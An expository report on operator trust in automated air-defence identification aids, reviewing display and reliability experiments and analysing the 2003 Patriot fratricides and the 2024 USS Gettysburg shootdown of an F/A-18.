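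The usual explanation is that status information leaves the last inference to the operator. Someone who reads "hostile" must still work out whether this aircraft, at this height and distance, meets the rules for firing, and may notice in the process that it is climbing inside a civil air route. If the display says "engage" instead, the operator can skip that reasoning and act without looking at the height or the route, losing a chance to catch the system's mistake.

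This explanation fits the results, but the experiment recorded what people decided, not how they reasoned. The line between status information and advice is also not sharp. The "F-14" tag on the large screen aboard Vincennes was status information, and it misled the crew badly. If standing orders require a crew to fire on every hostile aircraft, "hostile" means nearly the same thing as "engage". A readout such as "climbing through 10,000 feet, no IFF reply" leaves the operator much more to work out than "hostile" does, so if the explanation is right, it should also give more protection.

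Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested the idea on a different task in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Their 18 participants chose which friendly artillery unit should fire at which enemy unit. The targets were on the ground, and the choice resembled weapon assignment more than identification. One aid only showed relevant information, such as distances between units. Three others gave advice: a ranked list of all pairings, a short list of the best few, or a single best pairing. The aids were right 80% or 60% of the time.

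Participants made decisions faster with correct help of any kind than when working manually. When the aid that was usually right made a mistake, accuracy fell further with all three forms of advice than with information alone. When the less reliable aid made a mistake, accuracy fell whether it gave information or advice.

The gap between information and advice was clearer with the better aid, perhaps because people who had seen good advice four times out of five checked it less. But if the poorer aid had simply made everyone check, its mistakes should have done little harm, and they did harm whether it gave information or advice. Participants may have lacked the time to work out the answer from the raw data, or they may have had no better evidence than the aid.

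The ranked-list result is the most relevant to air defence. Although the list included every option and contained no instructions, its mistakes reduced accuracy more than mistakes in the information display did. Threat-evaluation software that sorts tracks from most to least dangerous produces the same kind of list. An operator who works down it from the top is taking advice about what to do first, though the software's designers may think of the ranking as status information.

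Rovira and colleagues concluded that designers who cannot guarantee reliable advice should instead provide information or tools for inspecting the raw data. Naval officers who tried early versions of the TADMUS display had asked for the same thing. Those officers could check the display against what they had learned in years at sea. Participants who learned a task in the laboratory have less experience with which to judge a recommendation, so these experiments may overstate how readily an experienced crew would follow bad advice.

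### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Another way to limit the damage is to tell people how often the aid is right, without changing its output. Much of the research on this comes from infantry combat. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a Canadian defence project on a device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with IFF on aircraft, the lack of a reply does not prove that the target is an enemy.

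Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a simulated combat identification aid in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Students played an infantry soldier who had to shoot enemies and spare friends, all on the ground. The aid marked each target as either a friend or unknown. The experimenters set the share of "unknown" targets that were enemies at either 67% or 80%, and told only some participants the figure.

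Simple arithmetic reproduces such rates. If 100 of 200 targets are enemies and the aid recognises 50 of the 100 friends, it marks the other 150 targets "unknown", and 100 of those (67%) are enemies. If it recognises 75 of the friends, 125 targets remain unknown and 80% of them are enemies. The rate depends on the mix of targets as well as on the equipment, as the share of correct warnings did in the earlier base-rate example.

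Counting how often people shoot at unknown targets is not enough to measure their reliance on such an aid, because a good soldier would shoot at many of them anyway. Bryant describes how the Toronto researchers used signal detection theory to solve this problem. They recorded the hit rate (how often a participant shot an enemy) and the false-alarm rate (how often a participant shot a friend). From these they calculated sensitivity, which is how well the person tells enemies from friends, and response bias, which is how ready the person is to shoot when the evidence is unclear.

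Each aid has a best response bias. Suppose shooting a friend and missing an enemy are equally bad, and friends and enemies are equally common. Without an aid, a soldier should shoot whenever the target looks more like an enemy than a friend. If 67% of the targets an aid labels "unknown" are enemies, the odds after that label are 2 to 1 in favour of an enemy, before the soldier considers the target's appearance. The soldier should then shoot unless the appearance favours a friend by more than 2 to 1. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the soldier should hold fire only if the appearance favours a friend by more than 4 to 1.

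The best bias also depends on the stakes. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as missing an enemy, a soldier with the 67% aid should shoot only when the target's appearance favours an enemy by at least 2 to 1. With the 80% aid, the soldier can shoot even when the target's appearance favours neither friend nor enemy. The researchers could compare each participant's bias with the best one. Participants who were too ready to shoot at unknown targets relied on the aid too much, and those who held back too often relied on it too little.

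Wang and colleagues found that people who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than people who did not. Those who had to estimate it themselves did so poorly, despite using the aid repeatedly. This casts doubt on the common hope that crews will learn an aid's reliability through experience. An air-defence crew may never learn whether a distant contact was hostile, and it sees far fewer real engagements than a student sees simulated ones.

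Participants who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief in its reliability did not correlate closely with reliance. Bryant takes this to mean that belief affects behaviour only by changing trust. That is possible, but correlations in a small experiment cannot establish it. Whatever the causes, belief and reliance can easily be weakly correlated even when each is moderately correlated with trust.

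In another experiment in the same project, researchers changed how the simulated aid was switched on and what form its feedback took, to see whether differences between the simulation and real prototypes mattered. The changes affected how much participants trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it.

A reliability rate announced in advance is only an average, so in *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) displayed the reliability of each reading, again in a simulated infantry task with ground targets. They compared a pie chart with a random mesh, a pattern that broke up as reliability fell. They also compared an integrated display, which showed identity and reliability in one symbol, with a display that showed them separately.

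Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the integrated display. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell friends from enemies, was better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a follow-up that used brief views of still scenes, this advantage appeared only when the aid's reliability was low. The integrated display probably succeeded partly because nobody could read the identity without also seeing how reliable it was. A separate gauge requires another glance, which a busy person can skip.

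Bryant concludes that good interface design produces appropriate trust as well as appropriate reliance. His results for the display experiment concern reliance and sensitivity, so the conclusion about trust goes beyond them.

In a related study, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements*, twelve US military police soldiers fired live rounds while wearing goggles that dimmed their sight to different degrees. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was right 100% or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects. This supports the idea that reliability matters outside a computer game, but it does not show whether telling the soldiers how reliable the aid was would have helped.

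Bryant also reports an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the people they met were friends, neutrals or enemies. When the instructions for a patrol warned of a general threat, the reservists reported more enemies but were not significantly better at finding the real ones. They also mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies, though this effect was only marginal. The experiment still suggests a limit to disclosure, because a crew that expects an attack, as the crew of Vincennes did, may treat "unknown, 67% hostile" as confirmation regardless of the percentage.

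### Drawing the uncertainty

Designers have also tried to show uncertainty in the symbol for a track. Ann Bisantz, an engineer at the University at Buffalo, has studied this with several groups of colleagues. In Finger and Bisantz's *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002), participants saw icons that became more degraded as the identification became less certain. Participants who had only the degraded icons did better on some measures than those with the other displays, and equally well on the rest. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, describe the task as radar identification and compare the result with similar improvements in locating submarines.

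A degraded icon is less exact than a number, and an operator might misread it. But *Displaying uncertainty* (Bisantz and two co-authors, 2005) found that participants could interpret pictures of uncertainty and used them in a decision much as they used numerical expressions.

The experiment closest to air defence was a computer game. In *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011) asked players to protect a city from missiles. Birds and planes also moved across the screen, and the software's identification of each object was uncertain. Players had to decide whether to destroy each object before it reached the city. According to a summary on the advat blog, *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations* (2014), the 24 players were aged 19 to 32 and had between 5 and 20 seconds for each object.

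The game compared four ways of drawing an object:

| Display | What the player saw |
|---|---|
| Most likely, solid | The likeliest type (missile, bird or plane), with no sign of doubt |
| Most likely, transparent | The likeliest type, with transparency to show the uncertainty |
| Missile probability | A missile icon, with transparency to show how likely a missile was |
| Switchable | Any of the above, as the player chose |

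One group of players also had the probability as a number beside each icon, and the other did not.

Players did best when they could switch between displays. The numbers made little difference. The solid icon resembles the ordinary practice of giving each track a single label, and it hides whether a track is 51% or 99% likely to be a missile. Switching may have helped because players could use different displays for different tasks, such as the solid icons to sort the traffic quickly and the missile probabilities to decide which object to shoot first. It may also have helped by giving players more control.

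When players could see probabilities, as pictures or as numbers, they fired at objects that were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles, so showing the uncertainty did not make them more cautious. Such a display can hold operators back, but it can equally show them that a 40% chance of a missile is too much to accept. Whether the earlier shots were better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If letting a missile through is nine times as bad as destroying a harmless object, firing makes sense at any probability above 10%, but if the reverse is true, it makes sense only above 90%. A player loses a few points for shooting down a simulated plane, while a real crew might kill hundreds of passengers.

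The published results concern performance and the timing of shots. They show that the display changed how people relied on the software's classification, but not whether it changed their trust in that classification.

Designers of newer target-recognition aids face the same choices. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System Performance for Decision-Making* compares two ways to show on a shared map how certain an aid was about its targets. One version printed the probability on a label beside each target. The other showed a dot and gave the probability only when the user moved the cursor over it. Users with the labels understood the situation better, and the labels ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities. The sample was small, and a battle simulation supplied the targets instead of a working recogniser.

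The TADMUS officers liked having details under the cursor, but they were looking up facts about a track that already interested them. A probability has to be visible before a person picks out a track, because it helps them decide which tracks deserve attention.

Gardony and colleagues propose a more unusual display for AI-aided target recognition. Each possible identity would appear in turn, for a share of the time that matches its probability. A target with a 1 in 10 chance of being friendly would appear as friendly in about one frame in ten. They base the idea on research, including work on hurricane maps and medical risks, in which people understood frequencies better than percentages. This display would make it hard to forget that an identification is uncertain. But an operator who glances at it for half a second might see only the unlikely identity, and fifty flickering tracks could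 make the screen unreadable. For air defence, the designers would need to test it with quick glances and many targets.

Designers can also try to train trust directly by giving people feedback on how well their trust matches the aid's performance. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this feedback together with greater transparency, meaning more information about the aid's advice. The feedback did not help people use the automation more accurately, and it did not add to the benefits of transparency. This is a reason not to treat overtrust as a fault in the operator that coaching can remove. People who learn that they trusted the aid too much last time still need information on the screen to judge whether to trust it this time.

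### When there is no time to read the evidence

All these displays give the operator more to take in. As Block (2013) notes in *Reducing Cognitive Load Using Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization*, showing the sources of uncertainty informs a decision but uses up limited attention. The main argument for a plain recommendation is based on this limit. If a missile will arrive in ten seconds and an operator needs twelve to read the evidence, the evidence is of no use, but the operator can still act on a recommendation such as "Engage".

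Let *r* be the share of cases in which the recommendation is right, *g* the accuracy gained over status information when it is right, and *c* the accuracy lost when it is wrong. The recommendation is better overall than status information if *r* × *g* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *c*, which means that *r* must exceed *c* / (*c* + *g*).

Crocoll and Coury's results suggest that *g*, the gain from a correct recommendation, is small when people have time to use status information. Suppose a correct recommendation adds 2 percentage points and a wrong one subtracts 20. Recommendations must then be right more than about 91% of the time to help on average. If time pressure raises the gain to 20 points, the threshold falls to 50%. But time pressure also makes a wrong recommendation harder to catch, and if the loss rises to 40 points, the threshold rises to 67%. A shorter deadline therefore strengthens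 the case for recommendations only if the gain grows proportionally more than the loss.

*Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) reports an early experiment that varied the workload of 24 people recruited from schools and universities in northern Virginia. Simulated aircraft moved down a screen towards the participants, who had about a minute to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. Participants earned six cents for every correct answer. At low load, there were six aircraft on the screen and a new one appeared every 11 seconds. At high load, there were fifteen, with a new one every 4 seconds.

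The computer used four cues, each of which was right 60% of the time. By following the majority and guessing when the cues were tied, it could be right about 65% of the time. Participants could also see which side of the screen an aircraft was on. This fifth cue was right 76% of the time, but the computer did not use it, and participants had to discover its value for themselves. It represents the kind of local knowledge that an experienced crew has and a program lacks. Someone who made the best use of all five cues would be right about 77% of the time.

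Each participant worked under three arrangements. In the manual arrangement, the participant identified every aircraft. In the override arrangement, the computer labelled every aircraft friendly or hostile, and its label stood unless the participant reversed it. In the screening arrangement, the computer labelled an aircraft only if at least three of its four cues agreed. It put a question mark on the others and left them for the participant to identify.

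The researchers concentrated on the aircraft, about a third of the total, for which the computer's cues split two against two. The best answer for these was to follow the fifth cue. The table shows how often participants did so; by guessing, they would have done so 50% of the time.

| Arrangement | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| Override | 71.7% | 64.5% |
| Screening | 72.2% | 70.9% |
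| Computer alone | 50.0% | 50.0% |

At low load, performance did not differ significantly between the arrangements. At high load, it fell in the manual and override arrangements but hardly changed with screening. The difference between screening and manual work was statistically significant (p = 0.005), while the difference between screening and override was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.074).

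The timing helps to explain why screening held up at high load. With a new aircraft every 4 seconds and a third of them unresolved, a question mark appeared about every 12 seconds, close to the rate at which all aircraft arrived at low load. Screening in effect gave participants the time they needed, and the question marks showed them which aircraft to check. In the override arrangement, a label based on a random guess looked the same as one based on four matching cues, so participants had to find the doubtful cases themselves.

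This is evidence that a firm answer on every track does not always serve a busy operator best. On these doubtful aircraft, participants did not do significantly better when the computer labelled every track than when it labelled none. But the comparison was a hard test for firm answers, because the computer had no information to offer when its cues were tied. The result might be different with a more accurate computer, or with a deadline of ten seconds instead of a minute. Participants also differed greatly, with the strongest giving the best answer 91% of the time and the weakest 56% across all six combinations of load and arrangement. An aid that hands its hardest cases to a human gains much less from someone like the weakest participant.

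The screening arrangement had another weakness, which the main comparison left out. In about one aircraft in five, three of the computer's cues agreed but the fifth cue pointed the other way. The fifth cue was strong enough that the computer's label was wrong in 58% of these cases. The computer could not detect the conflict, so it displayed a label without a question mark. A participant who had learned to look only at the question marks would have missed the conflict.

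## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The screening computer in that experiment sometimes gave an aircraft a firm label that was wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system acted on two false classifications and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot's software applied rules that engineers had written, so it was automation rather than AI that learns from data. Much of the public evidence on why the crews trusted the software comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

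### Approval or veto

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person gave Safeguard permission to start, the computer controlled the battle. Defenders would have accepted the risk of computer error in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded air where objects are harder to tell apart, so its computer has many more chances to mistake one for another.

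Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. Crews mostly had to choose between making the decisions themselves and handing them all to the computer. A more flexible design might let a crew hold back one doubtful track while the computer dealt with the rest.

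He also calls the rules brittle, meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Suppose a rule classifies an object as a missile if it descends towards the radar above a certain speed and gives no IFF reply. The rule will correctly identify most missiles, but it will also mistake a fast jet coming in to land with a broken transponder for one. A person might remember the friendly airfield nearby, which the rule doesn't take into account.

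Early studies, including Hawley's, found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in 1984 the Army instructed crews not to use it. Intercepting a ballistic missile, however, is too fast and complex for a person to take part in each step. Crews switched to automatic when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and they used it against ballistic missiles again in 2003, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco report in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005).

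### The Tornado

The first shootdown, of an RAF Tornado, happened at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British Board of Inquiry's findings. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, and its pilot had just begun to descend.

A Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer matched the Tornado's flight path to that of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on a radar's signal. The symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire on such a missile in self-defence, and they fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

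Several things had gone wrong before the Patriot crew saw the symbol. The classification rules were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not on those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had found the IFF working before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, so the aircrew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

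The battery's IFF equipment could query aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the power to the Tornado's IFF had failed, the aircraft would probably not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The board also lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that it was firing automatically. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a wider view of the air traffic, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

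The crew had about one minute to decide according to the British board, but less than 10 seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. They may have counted from different moments. A minute might have been long enough to ask the neighbouring battery what it saw, but ten seconds allowed little more than accepting or rejecting the label. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Waiting would therefore have been a useful check, but the crew had been trained to engage early.

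US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Automatic mode had no convenient step for this, so commanders told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

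| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch if an operator approves |
| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

The table shows how a crew could fire a missile without meaning to. In semi-automatic mode, making the launchers ready only prepares them to fire, and the crew decides later whether to do so. In automatic mode, the same action fires a missile if the computer already has a target.

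On 2 April, Patriot's computer falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, who supervised several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

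The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the target and destroys it by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker picked up a nearby F/A-18. The Register (2004) identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, and reports that two Patriot missiles brought him down.

In 2007 Hawley gave a different account, writing that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Pentagon advisers used similar words. In his later version, the computer tracked something that did not exist. If the later version is right, an IFF reply might not have prevented the death, because it can correct the label on a real aircraft but would not obviously have removed a false track elsewhere in the sky.

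An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, finding that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias. He doubted that the launch crew knew at the time that they had hit an aircraft.

### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the campaign. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. The board's explanation of the shootdowns overlaps with the British one and with Hawley's, but each emphasises different causes.

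| Investigators | Main causes | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| British Board of Inquiry (Tornado only) | Broad classification rules, failed IFF, isolated battery, firing doctrine and training, aircraft routing | IFF checks after take-off, cockpit warnings for every IFF failure, closer airspace planning |
| Defense Science Board | Poor IFF, no shared air picture, a largely automatic protocol in a sky full of friendly aircraft | Repair IFF, share tracks between systems, give operators more control |
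| Hawley | Automation designed without regard to the operator's job, and crews that trusted it too much | Redesign for effective human control, develop real expertise in crews |

The IFF explanation is strong for the Tornado. The British board states that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The Defense Science Board reports that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and its members were puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. If Hawley's later account of the F/A-18 is right, however, better IFF would not have saved that aircraft.

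The advisers' point about friendly traffic applies to both. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two of those flights, or about 0.005%. Yet US Patriot units made only eleven engagements, so those two were 18% of the total. As in the earlier example of warnings about rare hostile tracks, a very low error rate per friendly aircraft still produced a high share of wrong shots. The true error rate was probably even lower, since 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

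Hawley argues that the problem began with the designers, who automated whatever they could and left the operators to "take care of" the rest, without working out what the rest was or whether people could do it. In his view, the Army then failed to prepare crews for their new role. He had a personal stake in this argument because he had drafted a warning about automated air defence in 1992 and followed it with *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (1994). But the other two inquiries, which had no such stake, also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

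### Where the trust came from

Patriot's reputation rested on its success against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks the Army's pride in that success led to complacency. The success was disputed, and *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long public argument over two official Army studies and a competing analysis by two MIT scientists. Even an undisputed success against ballistic missiles would have shown little about whether the computer could tell a missile from a jet. There were anecdotal reports in 1991 of near misses with friendly aircraft caused by the computer confusing the two.

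Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before 2003 had already shown the software misclassifying tracks, but that this information did not reach operator training or the crews' standard procedures. The developers expected operators to compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

Commanders meanwhile encouraged what Hawley describes as a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". This makes sense if a missile is seconds away and the system has labelled it correctly, but it also removes the time in which a crew might discover that a label is wrong.

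Training reinforced the habit. The Army's board of inquiry criticised its "rote drills", in which crews practised fixed sequences until they could perform them quickly. Crews drilled this way look ready in an inspection. The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training, but that the training covered generic threats and did not teach the crew to spot false alarms. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts and had cut training time after 1991.

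Nobody measured the crews' trust, so investigators inferred it from what the crews did and how the Army had trained them. That inference is weaker for the Tornado than it may seem, because a crew that only half believed the symbol might still have fired. Waiting could have meant their deaths, the rules allowed the shot, and the IFF check had appeared to confirm the threat. Calibrated trust would have helped only if the crew had known that the classification was much less reliable for a lone descending track than for a ballistic missile.

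### How much the interface explains

In the Tornado case, the screen showed the crew only an identity, but under the rules of engagement that label was almost a recommendation to fire. The crew checked the label, but they relied on the missing IFF reply, which the computer had already counted as a sign of a missile. The check therefore added very little, although it felt like a second piece of evidence.

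A better display might have shown that the label rested partly on the missing reply, that the battery had been unable to interrogate in Mode 1, and that the flight path also fitted an aircraft descending to a nearby base. The TADMUS evidence panel worked this way, but it took time to read, and this crew had a minute at most. Doctrine also called for firing early, and a better display would not have fixed the broken IFF or the broad rules. The interface therefore seems to have been a minor cause here.

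It played a larger part in the loss of the F/A-18. The same order had two different effects depending on a mode set elsewhere, and the person giving it was not thinking of that mode. Hawley does not say what the director's screen showed, so it may have displayed the mode and the director overlooked it. Even if it did, a design in which "get ready" can mean "fire" makes this mistake easy to make, and a confirmation prompt stating that the system would fire would probably have prevented it.

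Some of the blame belongs to the people who improvised the standby procedure. They used a launcher setting as a safety catch, and apparently not everyone understood how it would behave. But they were working around an interface whose all-or-none design gave them no better way to get a second look, so it is hard to separate the flaws in the procedure from those in the interface.

### A minute of panic

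In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air-defence chief, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This is the central difficulty of supervisory control. Automation removes most of the operator's moment-to-moment work but adds components whose status somebody has to monitor. People are bad at monitoring because their attention drifts when nothing happens for hours, and a long run of correct results makes checking seem pointless.

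When something goes wrong, an operator who has only been monitoring the system must work out what is happening before acting, which may take most of the available minute. Someone who has been making the decisions all along already knows which aircraft are due back and which tracks have been behaving oddly. Skills also fade without use, so the operator is least practised at the task they have to take over. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the official rules on human control.

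However, failures of vigilance, in the narrow sense of lapsed attention, do not explain the shootdowns very well. Neither published account describes an operator who missed a signal for this reason. The crew that fired on the Tornado noticed the track, queried it and acted, and the tactical director noticed the false missile and gave an order. They lacked knowledge of the wider air picture, or of the software's weaknesses and current mode, and more alertness alone would not have given them that knowledge.

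### Changes after 2003

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the campaign, responded to the second shootdown by barring them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of action. No more ballistic missiles came that needed shooting down, so the rule was never tested, though it would probably have failed. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held authority over Patriot shots.

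Engineers also changed the controls. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a feature called Weapon Safe. Like the standby procedure, it prevents automatic launches, but it also requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. When switched on, it removes the ambiguity that led to the death of the F/A-18's pilot. Hawley calls it a step back from fully automated operation.

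The Army added more oversight to the chain of decisions, and trainers began to use scenarios based on the 2003 incidents. They taught crews to query the system for evidence that would confirm or contradict a classification. Hawley thinks perhaps the most important change was the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But courses did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became experts.

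The Army wrote a software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, partly to correct the faults of 2003, and prepared a unit to test it in 2005 and 2006. In the tests, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. He had watched the unit's preparation and found it inadequate, so the tests show that the combination of software and training was still unsafe, but not how much each contributed. In 2017 he reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the test script.

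In a study for the Army, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked worst, with an average of 6.9. Automation bias, or accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought, averaged only 3.0.

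Most of the soldiers said their training had stressed the danger so much that they would not simply defer to the computer when deciding whether to fire. That may be true, and it would be a change from 2003, but people who rely too much on a machine are poorly placed to notice that they do. The warrant officers, the technical specialists, worried more about automation bias than the others did, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. The researchers also found that the two problems were connected, because an operator who does not know how a fault affects the system has no reason to doubt what the system shows.

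The interviews describe a problem closely resembling the order that destroyed the F/A-18. A soldier might know which setting to change in response to a given message, but not how the change would affect the system. Not knowing the current mode averaged 4.3 in the ranking. Some soldiers dismissed this problem because their training covered it, while others thought it could lead crews to shoot a friendly aircraft. Shifts in a war zone lasted 12 to 24 hours, and crews seldom practised such long shifts at home.

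The Army has since planned to merge air and missile defence roles into a new specialty from October 2026, starting with about 300 soldiers (Terrill, 2026, *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS*). Whether this meets Hawley's criticism depends on how long the soldiers then stay at the console.

### When too little trust is the danger

Hawley argues that crews should not have to approve every shot in every situation, because operators who control the system too tightly will be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive together. If twelve missiles arrive within a minute and each approval takes ten seconds, one operator can deal with only six, and the other six get through because the crew did not trust the machine enough. The Defense Science Board also accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic protocol, but it recommended more operator control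 for the mixed conditions it expected in future wars.

Those conditions now exist. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* describes Army air defenders in 2026 as facing the largest air and missile defence fight in American history. Friendly aircraft are flying in the same airspace, and on 2 March 2026, early in the US war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es by mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suggests that a Kuwaiti fighter, not a Patriot battery, was responsible.

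A compromise that lets the computer fire on ballistic missiles but requires human approval for everything else protects friendly aircraft only if the computer can reliably distinguish ballistic missiles from other tracks. Patriot was already set to engage ballistic missiles automatically in 2003, when it misidentified the F/A-18 as one and destroyed it.

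## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The captain decided to shoot, whereas the Patriot launcher that destroyed an F/A-18 in 2003 had fired automatically. No AI recommendation is known to have played a part. Gettysburg had a newer version of Aegis, the combat system used on Vincennes. Several of the sources feeding the ship's screens had failed or were working badly, and the people on watch did not know.

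The Navy released its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. The summary does not mention equipment, which the investigation discusses at length.

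### The return to the carrier

Gettysburg directed air defence for the ships and aircraft in the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group. It was the first cruiser of its class to go through a deep modernisation that included its air-defence systems, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. But The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had returned to the Red Sea only three days before the shootdown and had operated with the strike group on seven of the previous 45 days.

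On 21 December, Truman's aircraft attacked targets in Yemen held by the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that had been firing on ships in the Red Sea. Gettysburg took no part in the planning. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand the timing of the strike, the plan for the aircraft's return or how the enemy might respond.

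The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes a US official as saying the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Commanders diverted some of the strike jets to help with the defence. According to Air Force Times, Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

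As the jets flew back to the carrier, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information centre. At about the same time, the ship's helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage. The radar on the E-2D, an early-warning aircraft overhead, had a fault, and so did the cruiser's own IFF. Some radio messages went unacknowledged. Watchstanders on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but two F/A-18s were still approaching the carrier. They appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for missiles.

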